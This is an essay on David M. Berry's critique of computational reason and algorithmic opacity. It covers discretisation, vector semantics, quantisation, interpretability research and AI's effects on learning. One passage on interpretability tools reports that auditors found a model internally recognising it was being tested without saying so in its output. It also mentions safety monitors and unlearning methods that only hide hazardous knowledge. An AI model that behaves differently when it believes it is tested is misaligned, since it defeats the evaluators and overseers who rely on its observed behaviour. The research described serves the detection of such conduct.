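# David M. Berry's critique of computational reason and algorithmic opacity

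## What Berry means by computational reason

David M. Berry is Professor of Digital Humanities at the University of Sussex, where he studies how software affects knowledge, culture and politics. He set out his position in two books, *The Philosophy of Software* (2011) and *Critical Theory and the Digital* (2014), and has since extended it to machine learning and large language models. His central claim is that computation has its own form of reasoning, computational reason, in which knowing a thing means putting it in calculable form.

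Berry draws mainly on the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists who gathered around the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt from the 1920s. Two of its best-known members, Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, wrote *Dialectic of Enlightenment* in exile in the United States in the 1940s. They argued that reason, which Enlightenment thinkers had expected to free people, had narrowed into a technique for getting things done. The School called this narrowed form instrumental reason, meaning reasoning that finds efficient means but no longer considers which ends are worth having. A hospital manager reasons instrumentally if she can work out the cheapest way to shorten a waiting list but has no accepted way of arguing about which patients ought to come first.

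In his 2014 book, Berry quotes Horkheimer's complaint that the average modern intellectual accepts only the authority of science, understood as classifying facts and calculating possibilities. Horkheimer adds that, on this view, saying that freedom is better than oppression is as empty as saying that an egg is better than milk. Grácio (2024) includes the passage in a set of extracts from the book.

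Berry also borrows the method of immanent critique, which judges a system by its own claims and concepts and shows where reality contradicts them. Someone using it to criticise a social network would compare the company's promise to bring friends closer together with the service's effect on friendships, rather than apply an outside standard such as scripture or a theory of the good life.

### The argument in five premises

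Berry has never set his argument out as a list. Put together from the books and essays, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Computation turns the world into discrete, calculable units.
2. This carries a norm: what cannot be calculated does not count as knowledge.
3. Systems built this way hide their workings.
4. People who rely on them lose practice in forming explanations.
5. Democracy needs citizens who can explain and contest decisions.

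If all five hold, a society that hands more and more of its decisions to computers also gradually weakens the abilities it needs to judge whether that was wise.

This reconstruction is tidier than Berry's own texts. *The Explainability Turn* (Berry 2023) ends with a research programme in three stages: developing a critical concept of explainability, creating new tools, and finally a "critique of computational reason". So twelve years after *The Philosophy of Software*, Berry still regarded the full theory as work to come. Parikka's review of that earlier book found many suggestive approaches to code but no single sustained argument, and thought Berry moved rather too smoothly between Heidegger, Lyotard, Foucault and others. The inferences connecting the premises therefore need at least as much checking as the premises themselves.

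### Cutting the world into units

A digital computer can process only what someone has encoded as separate values. This encoding is called discretisation, and *The Computational Turn* (Berry, 2011) treats it as the basis for everything else. Discretisation turns the continuous flow of experience into "a grid of numbers", which necessarily discards some information about the world, so Berry calls such methods subtractive. Discretisation is broader than binary code, and in *Questions of Digital Power and the Reanimation of Critical Theory* (Berry and Beer), an interview about his 2014 book, Berry complains that people too often treat the two as the same.

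Berry's most concrete example of discretisation is the compact disc, which he discusses in *A Contribution Towards A Grammar of Code*. A recorder measures the sound wave 44,100 times a second and rounds each measurement to one of the roughly 65,000 levels that 16 bits can represent. Berry holds that listeners with keen ears and expensive equipment can hear what is lost. By the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, however, that many samples are enough to rebuild every frequency below 22,050 hertz, a limit above the range of human hearing, leaving only a very small rounding error. Discretisation does discard something, but how much the loss matters depends on what the encoder needed to keep, and no theorem is known that settles this for social life as the sampling theorem does for sound.

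Once photographs, films, songs and letters are all numbers, one machine can handle them all. This is what Berry meant in *The Philosophy of Software* when he called code a "super-medium": it contains the separate media of the twentieth century and reshapes them into a new unity. Berry, in *The Vector Medium*, an essay of 2026, restates the claim and qualifies it. Under the common encoding, he now says, the old distinctions partly survived. A JPEG was still a photograph, and people still edited it with different software, and different professional habits, from those they used for a sound recording. (He thinks the vector spaces of recent AI models dissolve even that.)

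A social network might store a friendship as one row in a table, with two account numbers, a status and a date: 4471, 9026, accepted, 14 March 2014. The row records that the friendship exists and when it began. It also allows things that no pair of friends could do unaided, such as counting the acquaintances two strangers share or finding the shortest chain of friends between any two users. But it leaves out how the two met, whether one cares more than the other, whether one owes the other money, and whether they still speak. A designer can add columns, such as the number of messages per week, but each captures only one more aspect of the friendship on terms the designer picks, and a message count will register a long quarrel as closeness.

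The row also affects the friendship. In terms Berry borrows from the sociologist Bruno Latour, programmers *delegate* values and instructions to code, which then *prescribes* them back to people. Somebody decided that a friendship is mutual, has a start date and is either accepted or not, so users must answer yes or no to a question that friends seldom used to ask each other. *The heteronomy of algorithms* (heteronomy is rule from outside, the opposite of autonomy) makes a related point by comparing software with a shoe factory, where workers use tools on leather but do not normally use the leather to reshape the tools. In software, data and instructions have the same form, so anything inside the system can become material for changing it. Berry concludes that software changes what things are and how people can use them, as well as how people classify them.

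Designers partly choose how much information a record loses. In *The Philosophy Of Software*, a review of the book for the arts organisation Furtherfield, Myers (2011) recalls that many users of the social network Diaspora were relieved to find that its "Gender" field took free text, where other designs offered only "Male" or "Female". But a program can count answers far more easily when there are two options than when people can write anything.

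The first premise is true of digital computers more or less by definition, but it proves little alone. Parish registers, censuses and ledgers divided the world into units for centuries, and no one concludes that marriage is only a record because marriages are registered.

### From calculable to knowable

The fact that a machine can process only what someone has encoded does not establish the norm that only the encoded part counts as knowledge. Something has to happen among people to lead from the fact to the norm, and the second premise has to supply that step.

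Berry's best account of what happens is in *The heteronomy of algorithms*, and it starts with web forms. Job applications, subscriptions and college enrolments now go through forms that applicants cannot avoid and that reflect their designers' assumptions. If a form has no box for a circumstance, the applicant cannot report it and the official never learns of it. Organisations also change their procedures to suit the software they are buying. The categories then "leak", as Berry puts it, out of the computer systems into institutional habits, memories and norms. This can happen without anyone believing that what cannot be calculated is unreal, as long as people keep acting on what the system holds.

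That is why Berry says the phenomenon is "not merely ideological in form". He uses a separate word, "computationality", for the whole historical situation in which computational categories organise what people find intelligible. The idea comes from Martin Heidegger, who held that each epoch has its own basic understanding of what things are. Berry connects it to what Adorno called identity thinking, the habit of treating each particular thing as an instance of a general concept and losing sight of what makes it particular. The friendship table does this when it reduces the particular history between two people to "accepted".

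*The Explainability Turn* states the norm most plainly: when people confuse calculation with rational thinking, whatever they cannot reduce to number looks like illusion or metaphysics. Berry is applying to computers a complaint that Horkheimer made about science. In the 2014 book, as Grácio's extracts show, he adds that automation makes the problem more serious because people are tempted to let code "judge". In his example of a parking-ticket system, a parking rule is easy to encode, but a plea that the driver was taking a neighbour to hospital is harder, and if the system has no place for that plea, it no longer counts as a reason.

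Some people also actively promote the norm, or at least benefit from it. Computational ideology is the tendency to see computation as an independent force shaping society and not as something people built. In *Computational Determinism*, Berry (2024) describes how people come to treat formalised thought as the exemplary kind of thinking, when it is one kind among several, and to see a system's output as natural or inevitable. He compares this with Marx's account of the market, whose apparent laws of nature hide relations between people. One of his examples is the claim that social media algorithms only reflect what users prefer, which excuses the platform from having shaped those preferences. Another is the claim that AI will inevitably surpass human intelligence, which he says companies use to justify huge investments whatever the social cost. His second criticism would hold even if AI did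 surpass human intelligence, because he objects to calling this inevitable. People would still have decided to build it, and could have made decisions about the costs.

This evidence is only suggestive. Berry's examples of web forms and parking tickets illustrate a mechanism but do not show how widespread its effects are, and he offers no study in which people who worked with computers came to discount knowledge that cannot be calculated. He partly acknowledges this gap. When Beer asked whether digital media had transformed memory and cognition, Berry answered that changes in these capacities remained "an empirical question" and that he was more interested in why people had now begun to ask about them.

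### Computation or its owners

A sceptic could accept this whole account and still say that it has little to do with computation. On this view, the problem with the friendship table is the business model, because companies choose to store the columns that help them sell advertising.

Berry largely agrees. In *Computational Determinism* he attributes the concentration of wealth and power in a few technology companies to "specific business practices and policy decisions", and rejects the idea that computational logic produced it. In *Critical Digital Theory* (2024), an essay from the same month, he criticises theorists who speculate about the digital without attending to political economy. But this is hard to reconcile with the claim that computation has its own form of reason. If it is a mistake to treat computation as an independent force, it also looks like a mistake to say that computation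 brings a norm with it.

In *On Critical Theories and Digital Media*, a review of Berry's 2014 book, Gray (2015) names Adorno and Heidegger as the two thinkers to whom Berry owes most, but their ideas conflict here. A Heideggerian epoch includes everyone, even owners, and no change of ownership would end it. For Adorno, ways of thinking belong to a particular society with particular relations of power. Gray reports that Berry sides with Adorno where the two conflict and insists on the social and historical side. Berry's answers to Beer fit that reading, since he says that digital systems are products of capitalism and that capitalism is also restructuring itself through them. His remark in *The heteronomy of algorithms* that digital technologies are "not the sole driver" of social change fits it too. They make some ways of acting easier and others harder, within a given context.

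On the evidence Berry gives, I would say that computation imposes a constraint, because it can process only what somebody has encoded, and institutions determine whether that constraint becomes a norm. A cooperative that took over the social network could store different things about friends, but it would still need columns to store them in. Blaming only firms overlooks public bodies, which also run on forms and fines, and Horkheimer's complaints about calculation, which predate the software industry. Blaming only computation doesn't explain why Diaspora, using the same kind of machine, could offer a less restrictive field.

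### Whether calculation crowds out other reasoning

One of the best counterexamples comes from Berry's own *The Computational Turn*, where he quotes the literary scholar Tanya Clement on Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*. The book has almost 900 pages and 3,174 paragraphs but only about 5,000 different words, and critics had found it close to unreadable. Clement used text mining to chart the repetitions, saw that they clustered into two corresponding halves, and argued that the book was highly controlled, not chaotic. Counting gave her something new to interpret. Berry concludes that patterns need narrative before anyone can understand them. Pen and paper also changed the mind, and he says computer-supported thinking "doesn't have to be dehumanising".

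Other critical theorists give reasons to expect this. According to Wolff's summary in *Towards a Critical Theory of the Technosystem* (2019), the philosopher Andrew Feenberg argues in *Technosystem* (2017) that putting instrumental reason into practice requires value judgements. Someone has to decide what the friendship table is for before anyone can design it efficiently. If so, questions about ends never quite disappear, and people can reopen them and redirect the technology. Jürgen Habermas, of the Frankfurt School's second generation, held that people also reason to reach agreement, and that this communicative reason has its own standards. Berry's 2014 book leaves Habermas for later. Gray wanted to see how engaging with such later thinkers would change the argument, and in particular how Berry would answer Albrecht Wellmer's reservations about Adorno's critique of identity thinking.

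Berry has a partial answer, also taken from Adorno, who distinguished cover-concepts, which merely sort things into sets, from emphatic concepts such as freedom, which both describe something and carry a promise. In a social network's database table, "friend" is a cover-concept, since it picks out the rows marked "accepted". But the company chose the word because of what it promises, and users can notice that the promise has not been met. In *The heteronomy of algorithms*, Berry lists progress, communication, democracy and intelligence among the emphatic concepts that people attach to technology, and he sees in them a latent possibility of getting beyond instrumental reason. Immanent critique depends on that possibility, because nobody could make the criticism if computation had driven out every other way of reasoning.

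So the second premise is too strong as a universal claim. Clement was free to decide what her counts meant, but a person applying for a benefit through a web form can't decide what the recorded answers mean, and often the clerk handling the application can't either. A weaker premise fits both cases, namely that other kinds of knowledge lose their standing where institutions act only on what their systems record. This makes the rest of Berry's argument depend on how institutions behave, which is a real concession, though his remarks about business and policy already point toward it.

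### Digital Bildung

As a practical response, Berry wants a digital *Bildung*, an education for judging computation. *Bildung* is the German word for education as the formation of a whole person, and Wilhelm von Humboldt built his idea of the modern university around it in the early nineteenth century. Berry distinguishes digital *Bildung* from training in office software, such as courses for the European Computer Driving Licence.

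Berry's account of computational reason includes a skill he calls iteracy, the ability to read, write and run code. The name is modelled on literacy and numeracy and comes from iteration, the repetition of instructions in a loop. Iteracy extends beyond professional programming, and Berry tells his students that they are already programming when they set a phone alarm. An experienced reader of code moves between the text of a program, its behaviour while running and the system as a whole, and pauses the program at chosen points to see what it is doing. Berry also wants readers to ask who wrote the code, in what economic setting and for what purpose. They would ask why the status column in the friendship table allows so few values and whose income depends on the answer. People who have seen someone choose the columns are less likely to confuse them with the friendship itself.

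Reviewing Berry's work, Parikka doubted that university managers concerned with profitability would welcome Heidegger in introductory computing classes, and noted that Berry had said little about the political economy of universities. *The heteronomy of algorithms* partly addresses this by criticising vocational teaching and mass-delivery platforms. Gray, another reviewer, questioned the ideals behind the programme. Berry responds to black boxes with "glass boxing" and recommends hacking and taking software apart, but libertarian hackers and Silicon Valley pundits also admire disruption by people who understand computers, and many different political projects have used transparency. Gray asked what made Berry's version of transparency critical, and found only an undeveloped allusion to transparency as an ideology.

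Myers makes the more technical criticism that *The Philosophy of Software* treats code mainly as text, following programs from their source down to machine language, and says little about algorithms as they run or the architecture of large applications. A citizen with perfect iteracy could read every line of the program that records her friendships and still not know what it will do with them, because that also depends on the data and the other systems it runs alongside.

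## How opacity changes from source code to neural networks

Berry's third premise is that systems built on calculation hide their workings, and he applies it to three situations. A company can keep readable code from the public. A program can follow rules that were derived from data and not written by anyone. And even when people have all of a neural network's weights, the numbers set in training that determine what it does, Berry thinks the weights contain nothing to read.

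The first and most familiar situation is a program whose rules are hidden from its users. Suppose a social network's friend suggestions include everyone who lives in the user's town and shares at least five friends with them. The user sees only the suggestions, and the company treats the rule as a trade secret. A programmer who got hold of the source code could find the rule, though this could take a long time because real programs can run to millions of lines. Berry's early remedies, teaching people to read code and opening up black boxes, make sense here because the rule exists as text.

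### Rules that nobody wrote

Suppose the company switches to machine learning. Its engineers collect millions of past suggestions, each marked as accepted or ignored, and run a program that adjusts a model's weights until the model is good at predicting which suggestions people accept. The engineers wrote the training program without writing any rule about who should meet whom.

Berry, in *Prolegomenon to a Media Theory of Machine Learning* (2017), names two sides of a machine learning system. *Compute-computing* is the active side, the learning process that builds a model from data. *Compute-computed* is the resulting model, which can classify new data but cannot by itself produce another network. He adapts the pair from the philosopher Baruch Spinoza's distinction between nature as a creative power (*natura naturans*) and nature as the thing created (*natura naturata*). One of Berry's examples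 is an archive of English broadside ballads that uses a neural network to classify woodblock illustrations. Training the network on images is compute-computing, and the trained classifier that matches a new woodblock to similar ones is compute-computed.

Berry compares a machine learning system to an onion, with conventional code on the outside and a learned model inside. Anyone with the source code can read the outer layers, including the training program, but these layers do not contain the rule the model has learned. Publishing the code therefore no longer reveals how the system decides.

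People still make important decisions about which data to use and what counts as success, and Berry notes that "engineer-artisans" often tune neural networks by hand. If the social network counts every accepted request as a success, somebody made that choice about friendship and wrote it in ordinary code, where others could find and criticise it.

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, which Berry cites, distinguishes three causes of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies and states, the public's lack of technical skill, and a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many variables and the way people reason. Berry's work on code had already dealt with secrecy and skill, and his work on machine learning deals with the mismatch. Burrell illustrates the mismatch with a network that identifies handwritten digits without breaking the task into steps a person would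 recognise, such as looking for a closed loop or a diagonal line. On Burrell's account, the mismatch depends on both the system and the people trying to understand it, so better tools might reduce it, but Berry has since made a stronger claim.

### Meaning as position

In February 2026 Berry, in *Vector Theory*, turned to how large language models represent words. A model turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that gives its position in a space of many dimensions. Real models use hundreds or thousands of numbers per word, but two are enough to show the idea:

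| Word | Royal rank | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | 1 |
| woman | 1 | 3 |
| king | 4 | 1 |

Subtracting *man* from *king* leaves (3, 0), a step up in rank with no change of gender. Adding *woman* gives (4, 3), which is where *queen* belongs. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google reported this pattern in real word vectors in 2013. (In practice the program looks for the word nearest to the computed point, leaving out the three it started from.)

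Berry concludes that a word's meaning in these systems is its position. The meaning of "justice" depends on where it lies relative to "fairness", "law" and "revenge", and it changes if those words move. Programs commonly compare two vectors by cosine similarity, which measures the angle between them. Berry says that a definition in older symbolic computing drew a boundary, whereas here it gives a location. The training text determines which words are close together, so "Iranian" can end up near "terrorism" and "sanctions" without any engineer intending it.

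The toy example is easier to interpret than a real model because its columns are labelled. Nobody labels the dimensions of a trained model, and a property such as gender usually runs as a direction across many of them. A reader can learn nothing from a single weight of 0.0173. Berry calls weights "calculable" but "asemantic", because a computer can multiply them but they do not stand for anything. He therefore calls their opacity "ontological", meaning that it is part of what the system is and that better interpretability methods would not remove it.

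### From rounding to politics

Berry also makes an argument about the numbers themselves. Mathematical vector spaces use infinitely precise numbers, which computers cannot store. In *What is Vector Space?* (March 2026), Berry concentrates on bfloat16, a Google format that has become standard for training. It stores each number in 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the scale, and seven for the fraction. Seven fraction bits divide the interval from 1 to 2 into 128 steps, so the next number after 1 is 1.0078125, and 1.002 and 1.003 both become 1. In *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic?*, Higham (2020) puts the precision at about three decimal digits, compared with eight for the usual 32-bit format. Companies often compress a finished model further through quantisation. At 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values.

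Berry draws a political conclusion from this. "Solidarity" and "compliance" name different relationships to power, but both appear in writing about workplaces and institutions, so a model may place them close together. He argues that if the grid is too coarse to separate them, the blurred concept moves towards the average of its contexts. That average is probably closer to compliance, because institutions and management writers produce so much text about it. He calls this "vector conformism". He also thinks some imprecision helps a model generalise, so engineers cannot simply remove it.

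The first of the argument's two steps, that rounding merges nearby concepts, looks wrong for bfloat16. The example of 1.002 and 1.003 concerns one number, and the gaps between values in the format shrink as the numbers do, so 0.002 and 0.003 stay easily distinct. Rounding to the nearest available value changes each coordinate by at most about one part in 256, so the whole vector moves by at most that fraction of its length and tilts by less than a quarter of a degree. Two words with a cosine similarity of 0.99, close enough to pass for duplicates, are still about eight degrees apart. Small errors can build up over many layers of calculation, but chips limit this. Higham describes an Intel design that multiplies bfloat16 numbers and adds up the results in 32 bits.

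Four-bit storage is a more serious case because the errors are much larger. In *Brain Numbers* (2026), Berry reports that Tim Dettmers and Luke Zettlemoyer ran 35,000 experiments and found that a model with 60 billion weights at 4 bits outperforms one with 30 billion at 8 bits, which uses the same memory. Below 4 bits, quality drops sharply. Berry suspects that good average scores could still hide losses on particular distinctions. In *What is Vector Space?* he mentions "suggestive evidence" that fine discrimination degrades first, but cites none, and in *Brain Numbers* he concedes that which distinctions survive compression "is not well understood".

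*How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, a 2024 paper by Kelly Marchisio and colleagues, gives some outside support to the general worry. It found that compression did the most harm to languages in non-Latin scripts. In Japanese, automatic tests showed an average drop of 1.7%, while human evaluators reported a drop of 16% on realistic prompts. So compression can hurt some users much more than others, and standard tests can miss the harm. But these findings are about languages and do not show that political concepts drift.

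The second step is that the blur favours dominant usage. Rounding can't cause this bias, because it moves numbers up or down regardless of which word is more common. The bias has to come from training, and Berry names the training data and the loss function (the error score that training reduces) as "the primary drivers". A model trained on the same management literature in 32 bits would presumably learn the same bias. Compression might add to it, since engineers who tune a compressed model to keep its average error low will mostly preserve common uses of words.

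An experiment could separate these effects. Researchers would store one model at 32, 16, 8 and 4 bits and give each version passages in which only the context shows whether "solidarity" or "compliance" fits. They would also test Berry's other pairs, such as "critique" and "complaint", and some politically neutral pairs that are equally hard for the 32-bit version. The results would support Berry's argument if errors rose faster on his pairs than on the neutral ones as precision fell, and mostly favoured the more common word. They would count against it if errors rose equally on all pairs or did not favour the more common word. If the 32-bit version already showed the whole bias, his criticism of training data would still stand, but reduced precision would not explain the bias.

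### Whether there is anything to read

Mechanistic interpretability research, which tries to work out which computations inside a network produce its behaviour, challenges the claim that opacity is ontological. In *Vector Theory*, Berry describes this research as an attempt to "re-impose symbolic description" on a system that does not work symbolically. He accepts that it has produced insights, but says it tends to find isolated circuits and recovers nothing like a model's knowledge as a whole.

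Berry is right if he means only that a single weight has no meaning. A single letter in a novel has none either, but larger patterns can still be meaningful. In the toy example, neither 1 nor 3 means anything without the labels, but the step from *man* to *woman* does.

The stronger reading, that no level of the network has a description people could understand, is an empirical claim with known counterexamples. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which 9 plus 5 is 2. The network had learned to turn numbers into angles and combine them as rotations. Nobody wrote that rule, and the researchers recovered it from the weights. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz draw on findings like this to argue that models develop something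 functionally similar to human understanding. A model can learn to connect many appearances of the same thing, track facts about the world, and sometimes replace memorised answers with a compact circuit. They add that this remains very different from human understanding, partly because a model can run several mechanisms in parallel for one task.

A large language model is far more complex than a small network that does clock arithmetic, and for years larger networks seemed impossible to interpret. Their individual neurons, the units that each compute one number, seemed to mix unrelated concepts. The best-known example responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers had misread this evidence. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations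 separately, Cammarata reports that roughly 90% of those in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Some odd combinations make sense given how the neuron developed. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

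A companion paper in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), tested the idea more formally on a related model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron, and a second model given that description could distinguish passages that would activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that there is nothing in a neural network to read. Reading neurons can also reveal knowledge that doesn't show in a model's answers. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined methods meant to make models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge and found that most of those tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

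Still, this account is far from complete. The descriptions by Tigges and colleagues work best when a neuron fires strongly, and Berry could reply that marginal meanings may lie in the weak activations. Larger models add another difficulty. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the number of neurons needed for near-normal predictions on each token, or piece of text, rose about twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, although the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. MIT Technology Review, in a story summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026), reported that Chris Potts of Stanford regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch. It also reported that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

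Besides neurons, Goodfire studies concept manifolds, in which one concept occupies a region with its own shape. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes how the concept of a rabbit takes up a few dimensions of an image model, with the ears in one place and the face in another. This supports Berry's view that meaning is position, but also shows that researchers can sometimes interpret the positions. Balsam expects the field to need several tools for different parts of a model.

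*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), dated 3 December, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to understand networks fully and towards safety work with results in 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had announced a year earlier.

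*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced one such translation tool, which uses two copies of a language model. One copy turns a vector from inside the model into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped auditors find cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention it. Training does not directly reward true descriptions, so a fluent one can still mislead, and the researchers checked their case studies by other methods.

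On this evidence, "ontological" is too strong. People can read parts of these networks, sometimes well enough to predict what the parts will do, but nobody can yet read a large network as a whole. Berry's own wording sometimes fits this better than his thesis does, because it describes a gap in knowledge. A note in *Vector Theory* says the weights resist symbolic description "for now", and *Brain Numbers* says that we cannot "yet" interpret them very well.

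### Whose concepts, whose instruments

Beatrice Fazi, a philosopher who also works at Sussex, gives a different reason to doubt that people can understand these systems. In *Beyond Human* (2021), Fazi argues that human modes of representation do not constrain deep learning. A network forms its own abstractions, which may be incommensurable with human concepts, meaning that the two share no common measure. Berry finds no meaning in the weights but thinks society shapes them heavily, since people wrote the training texts and companies selected them. Fazi treats the network's way of abstracting as much more independent.

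The interpretability results fit neither view neatly. A neuron for "do it yourself" matches a concept people already have a name for. The clock-arithmetic network used a method that isn't taught in school, but mathematicians could follow it once they had found it. So a method can be quite unlike human reasoning and still be intelligible. Fazi's position would look stronger if the rebuilt vectors in experiments like Anthropic's remained inaccurate however good the tools became, because that would mean words couldn't fully describe what is in the network.

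Berry's main reply to interpretability research is about who does it. When Anthropic or Google map their own models, he writes in *Vector Theory*, this is "capital developing better instrumentation for its own infrastructure". The findings can still be true, and outsiders can check some of them, since Goodfire worked on open models and Anthropic released its training code for the translation method. But Berry has a good point about access, because ownership now keeps people from reading weights as it used to keep them from reading source code. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's work but notes that outsiders have no idea whether it applies to company models whose architecture is not public.

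Berry raises another worry in a note to *What is Vector Space?*. If training has already pulled contested meanings towards dominant ones, researchers may find the dominant meanings, label them as clean features and overlook the meanings that were lost. This is hard to test as it stands, because a messy neuron would count as evidence of opacity and a tidy one as evidence of conformism. But the tools can detect minority uses. Tigges and colleagues, for example, describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second use for tornadoes. Researchers could check whether a neuron's description predicts its response to "solidarity" as well in union leaflets as in management manuals.

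Berry leaves open whether interpretability could become a "critical technical practice" that makes models accountable and not just easier to manage. Better tools alone would not achieve this. For example, when a user wonders why a social network keeps suggesting a particular stranger, the company has the model's weights and the tools to interpret them, but this doesn't help the user, who has neither.

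## What computation does to thought and to political power

Berry's fourth premise is that people who rely on opaque systems lose practice in forming explanations. Psychologists can test this premise more directly than those about code and weights, and experiments on learning have begun to test it. Berry approaches it through a theory of how tools become people's surroundings.

### From tools to surroundings

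The theory starts from a distinction drawn by Alfred Lotka, a pioneer of mathematical biology, and taken up by the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen. It separates the endosomatic instruments an animal is born with, such as legs, claws and wings, from the exosomatic instruments people make outside their bodies, such as a club that extends the arm. The philosopher Karl Popper extended the idea to thinking. He wrote that people made paper, pencils and libraries instead of growing better memories, and that once a thought was on paper, other people could criticise it.

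Berry added a third term in *Infrasomatization* (2016). *Infra* is Latin for "below", and infrasomatization means building computation into the infrastructure that shapes thought and social life. A student can put down a pencil, but she can't avoid the software her university uses for admissions, reading lists and marking, which determines in advance much of what she can find or submit. The categories overlap, since Berry says some exosomatic tools become infrasomatic when people build them into the environment. A spell-checker could be a tool for a novelist at home and infrastructure in an office that requires it.

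Libraries and postal systems seem to qualify too. Berry replies that computational infrastructure keeps changing as people use it. *The Explainability Turn* gives the example of Amazon's cloud service, which grows more capable by learning from its customers' activity, until leaving becomes too expensive for them. That looks more like a difference of speed and ownership than of kind. It also leaves room for political action, and the 2016 essay allows for "tactical" infrasomatizations that activists or universities could build for their own ends.

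### The skipped step

Berry's main example of computation's effect on thought is autocomplete. He describes cognition as a "synthetic faculty", meaning that people connect separate things into a judgement and can then decide.

Suppose a tenant complains about damp, and a month later her landlord announces a rent increase. She types "can my landlord" into a search engine, which suggests "can my landlord raise my rent", based on what other people have typed. That is close enough, so she clicks and reads about notice periods. If she had kept typing, she might have asked whether the landlord was raising the rent to punish her for complaining. The search engine supplied a question before she had finished forming her own, and the company that runs it can use her click as evidence that the suggestion was good.

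In *Generation Vector*, a 2026 essay about people born after roughly 2007, Berry applies the same reasoning to language models. He argues that writing assistants can shape which arguments people make as well as how they phrase them.

The tenant's case shows how a person can skip a judgement once, but premise 4 requires that skipping such judgements many times weakens the ability to make them. The program could also have helped her by suggesting "can my landlord raise my rent because I complained". That would have linked the rent increase to her complaint, and she could have judged whether the link fitted her case.

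Berry separates "dead friction", such as retyping drafts and formatting citations, from "living friction", such as struggling to express a half-formed thought or answer a good counterargument. He worries that AI removes both, which he calls cognitive anaesthetics. He also recalls Socrates' warning in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing would make people forgetful. Berry says writing did change memory, but people put the freed effort to other uses. He leaves open whether language models are different because they take over thinking itself and not just storing information.

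The evidence in *Generation Vector* is mainly comments from teenagers. Craig, 18, feels his friends let AI think for them when they ask it everyday questions. Peter, 17, finds that it brings up things he had missed. These comments are opinions and don't measure thinking. Berry himself points out that researchers have repeatedly contested an earlier generational claim, that "digital natives" who grew up with computers had different cognitive structures.

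Experiments elsewhere give the premise firmer support. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested chatbots with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone sat unaided. Students with a chatbot that withheld answers and gave hints written with teachers' input did far better in practice than those without a chatbot, and about as well on the exam.

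Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found something similar among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Participants who used the assistant to ask about concepts did better than those who had it write the code.

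So people can learn less of a skill when a system exercises it for them, and how much less depends on the system's design and how they use it. This fits Berry's distinction between living and dead friction fairly well, but it is a narrower result than premise 4. Both experiments studied people acquiring a skill over a short period, whereas Berry is concerned with how years of dependence affect a general ability to explain and judge. A closer test would give people a disputed decision, such as a refused benefit claim, and compare how well long-term users and non-users of AI could work out the grounds for an appeal. It would also need to follow the same people over time, because those who find such reasoning hard may be the ones who turn to AI.

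### The Inversion

Autocomplete intervenes while a person is thinking. Berry's more recent work is about the material people think with, once machines produce much of it.

Berry (2025), in *Synthetic media and computational capitalism*, takes his central term, the Inversion, from YouTube. In 2013 the site had as much traffic from bots posing as people as from human visitors, and some employees feared that its fraud-detection system would start treating the bots as real and the people as fake. They called this the inversion. Berry uses the term for the point at which machine-made culture overwhelms human-made culture and changes what counts as authentic. Past that point, people would assume that a song or an essay came from a machine unless someone proved otherwise.

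Berry's most concrete example is music streaming. Someone uses software to generate endless variations of ambient music, uploads the tracks to a service such as Spotify, and runs a network of fake accounts that play them continuously. The service pays a small royalty on each play. Berry describes this as a closed circuit in which human listeners become almost incidental. But the money comes from subscribers and advertisers outside the circuit, who pay because people listen, so the scheme depends on a human audience.

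To show the scale, Berry writes that up to 10% of all streams in 2021 may have been artificial. He cites a 2023 article by King in *Digital Music News* whose headline is a question: "Are 10% of Spotify Streams Really 'Fake'?" Even if the figure is right, it measures fake listening. Plays that a manager buys for a human singer count toward it just as much as a bot network's plays of generated tracks. The figure could show that fake audiences are a substantial business, but not how much music machines make or how much of that music people hear.

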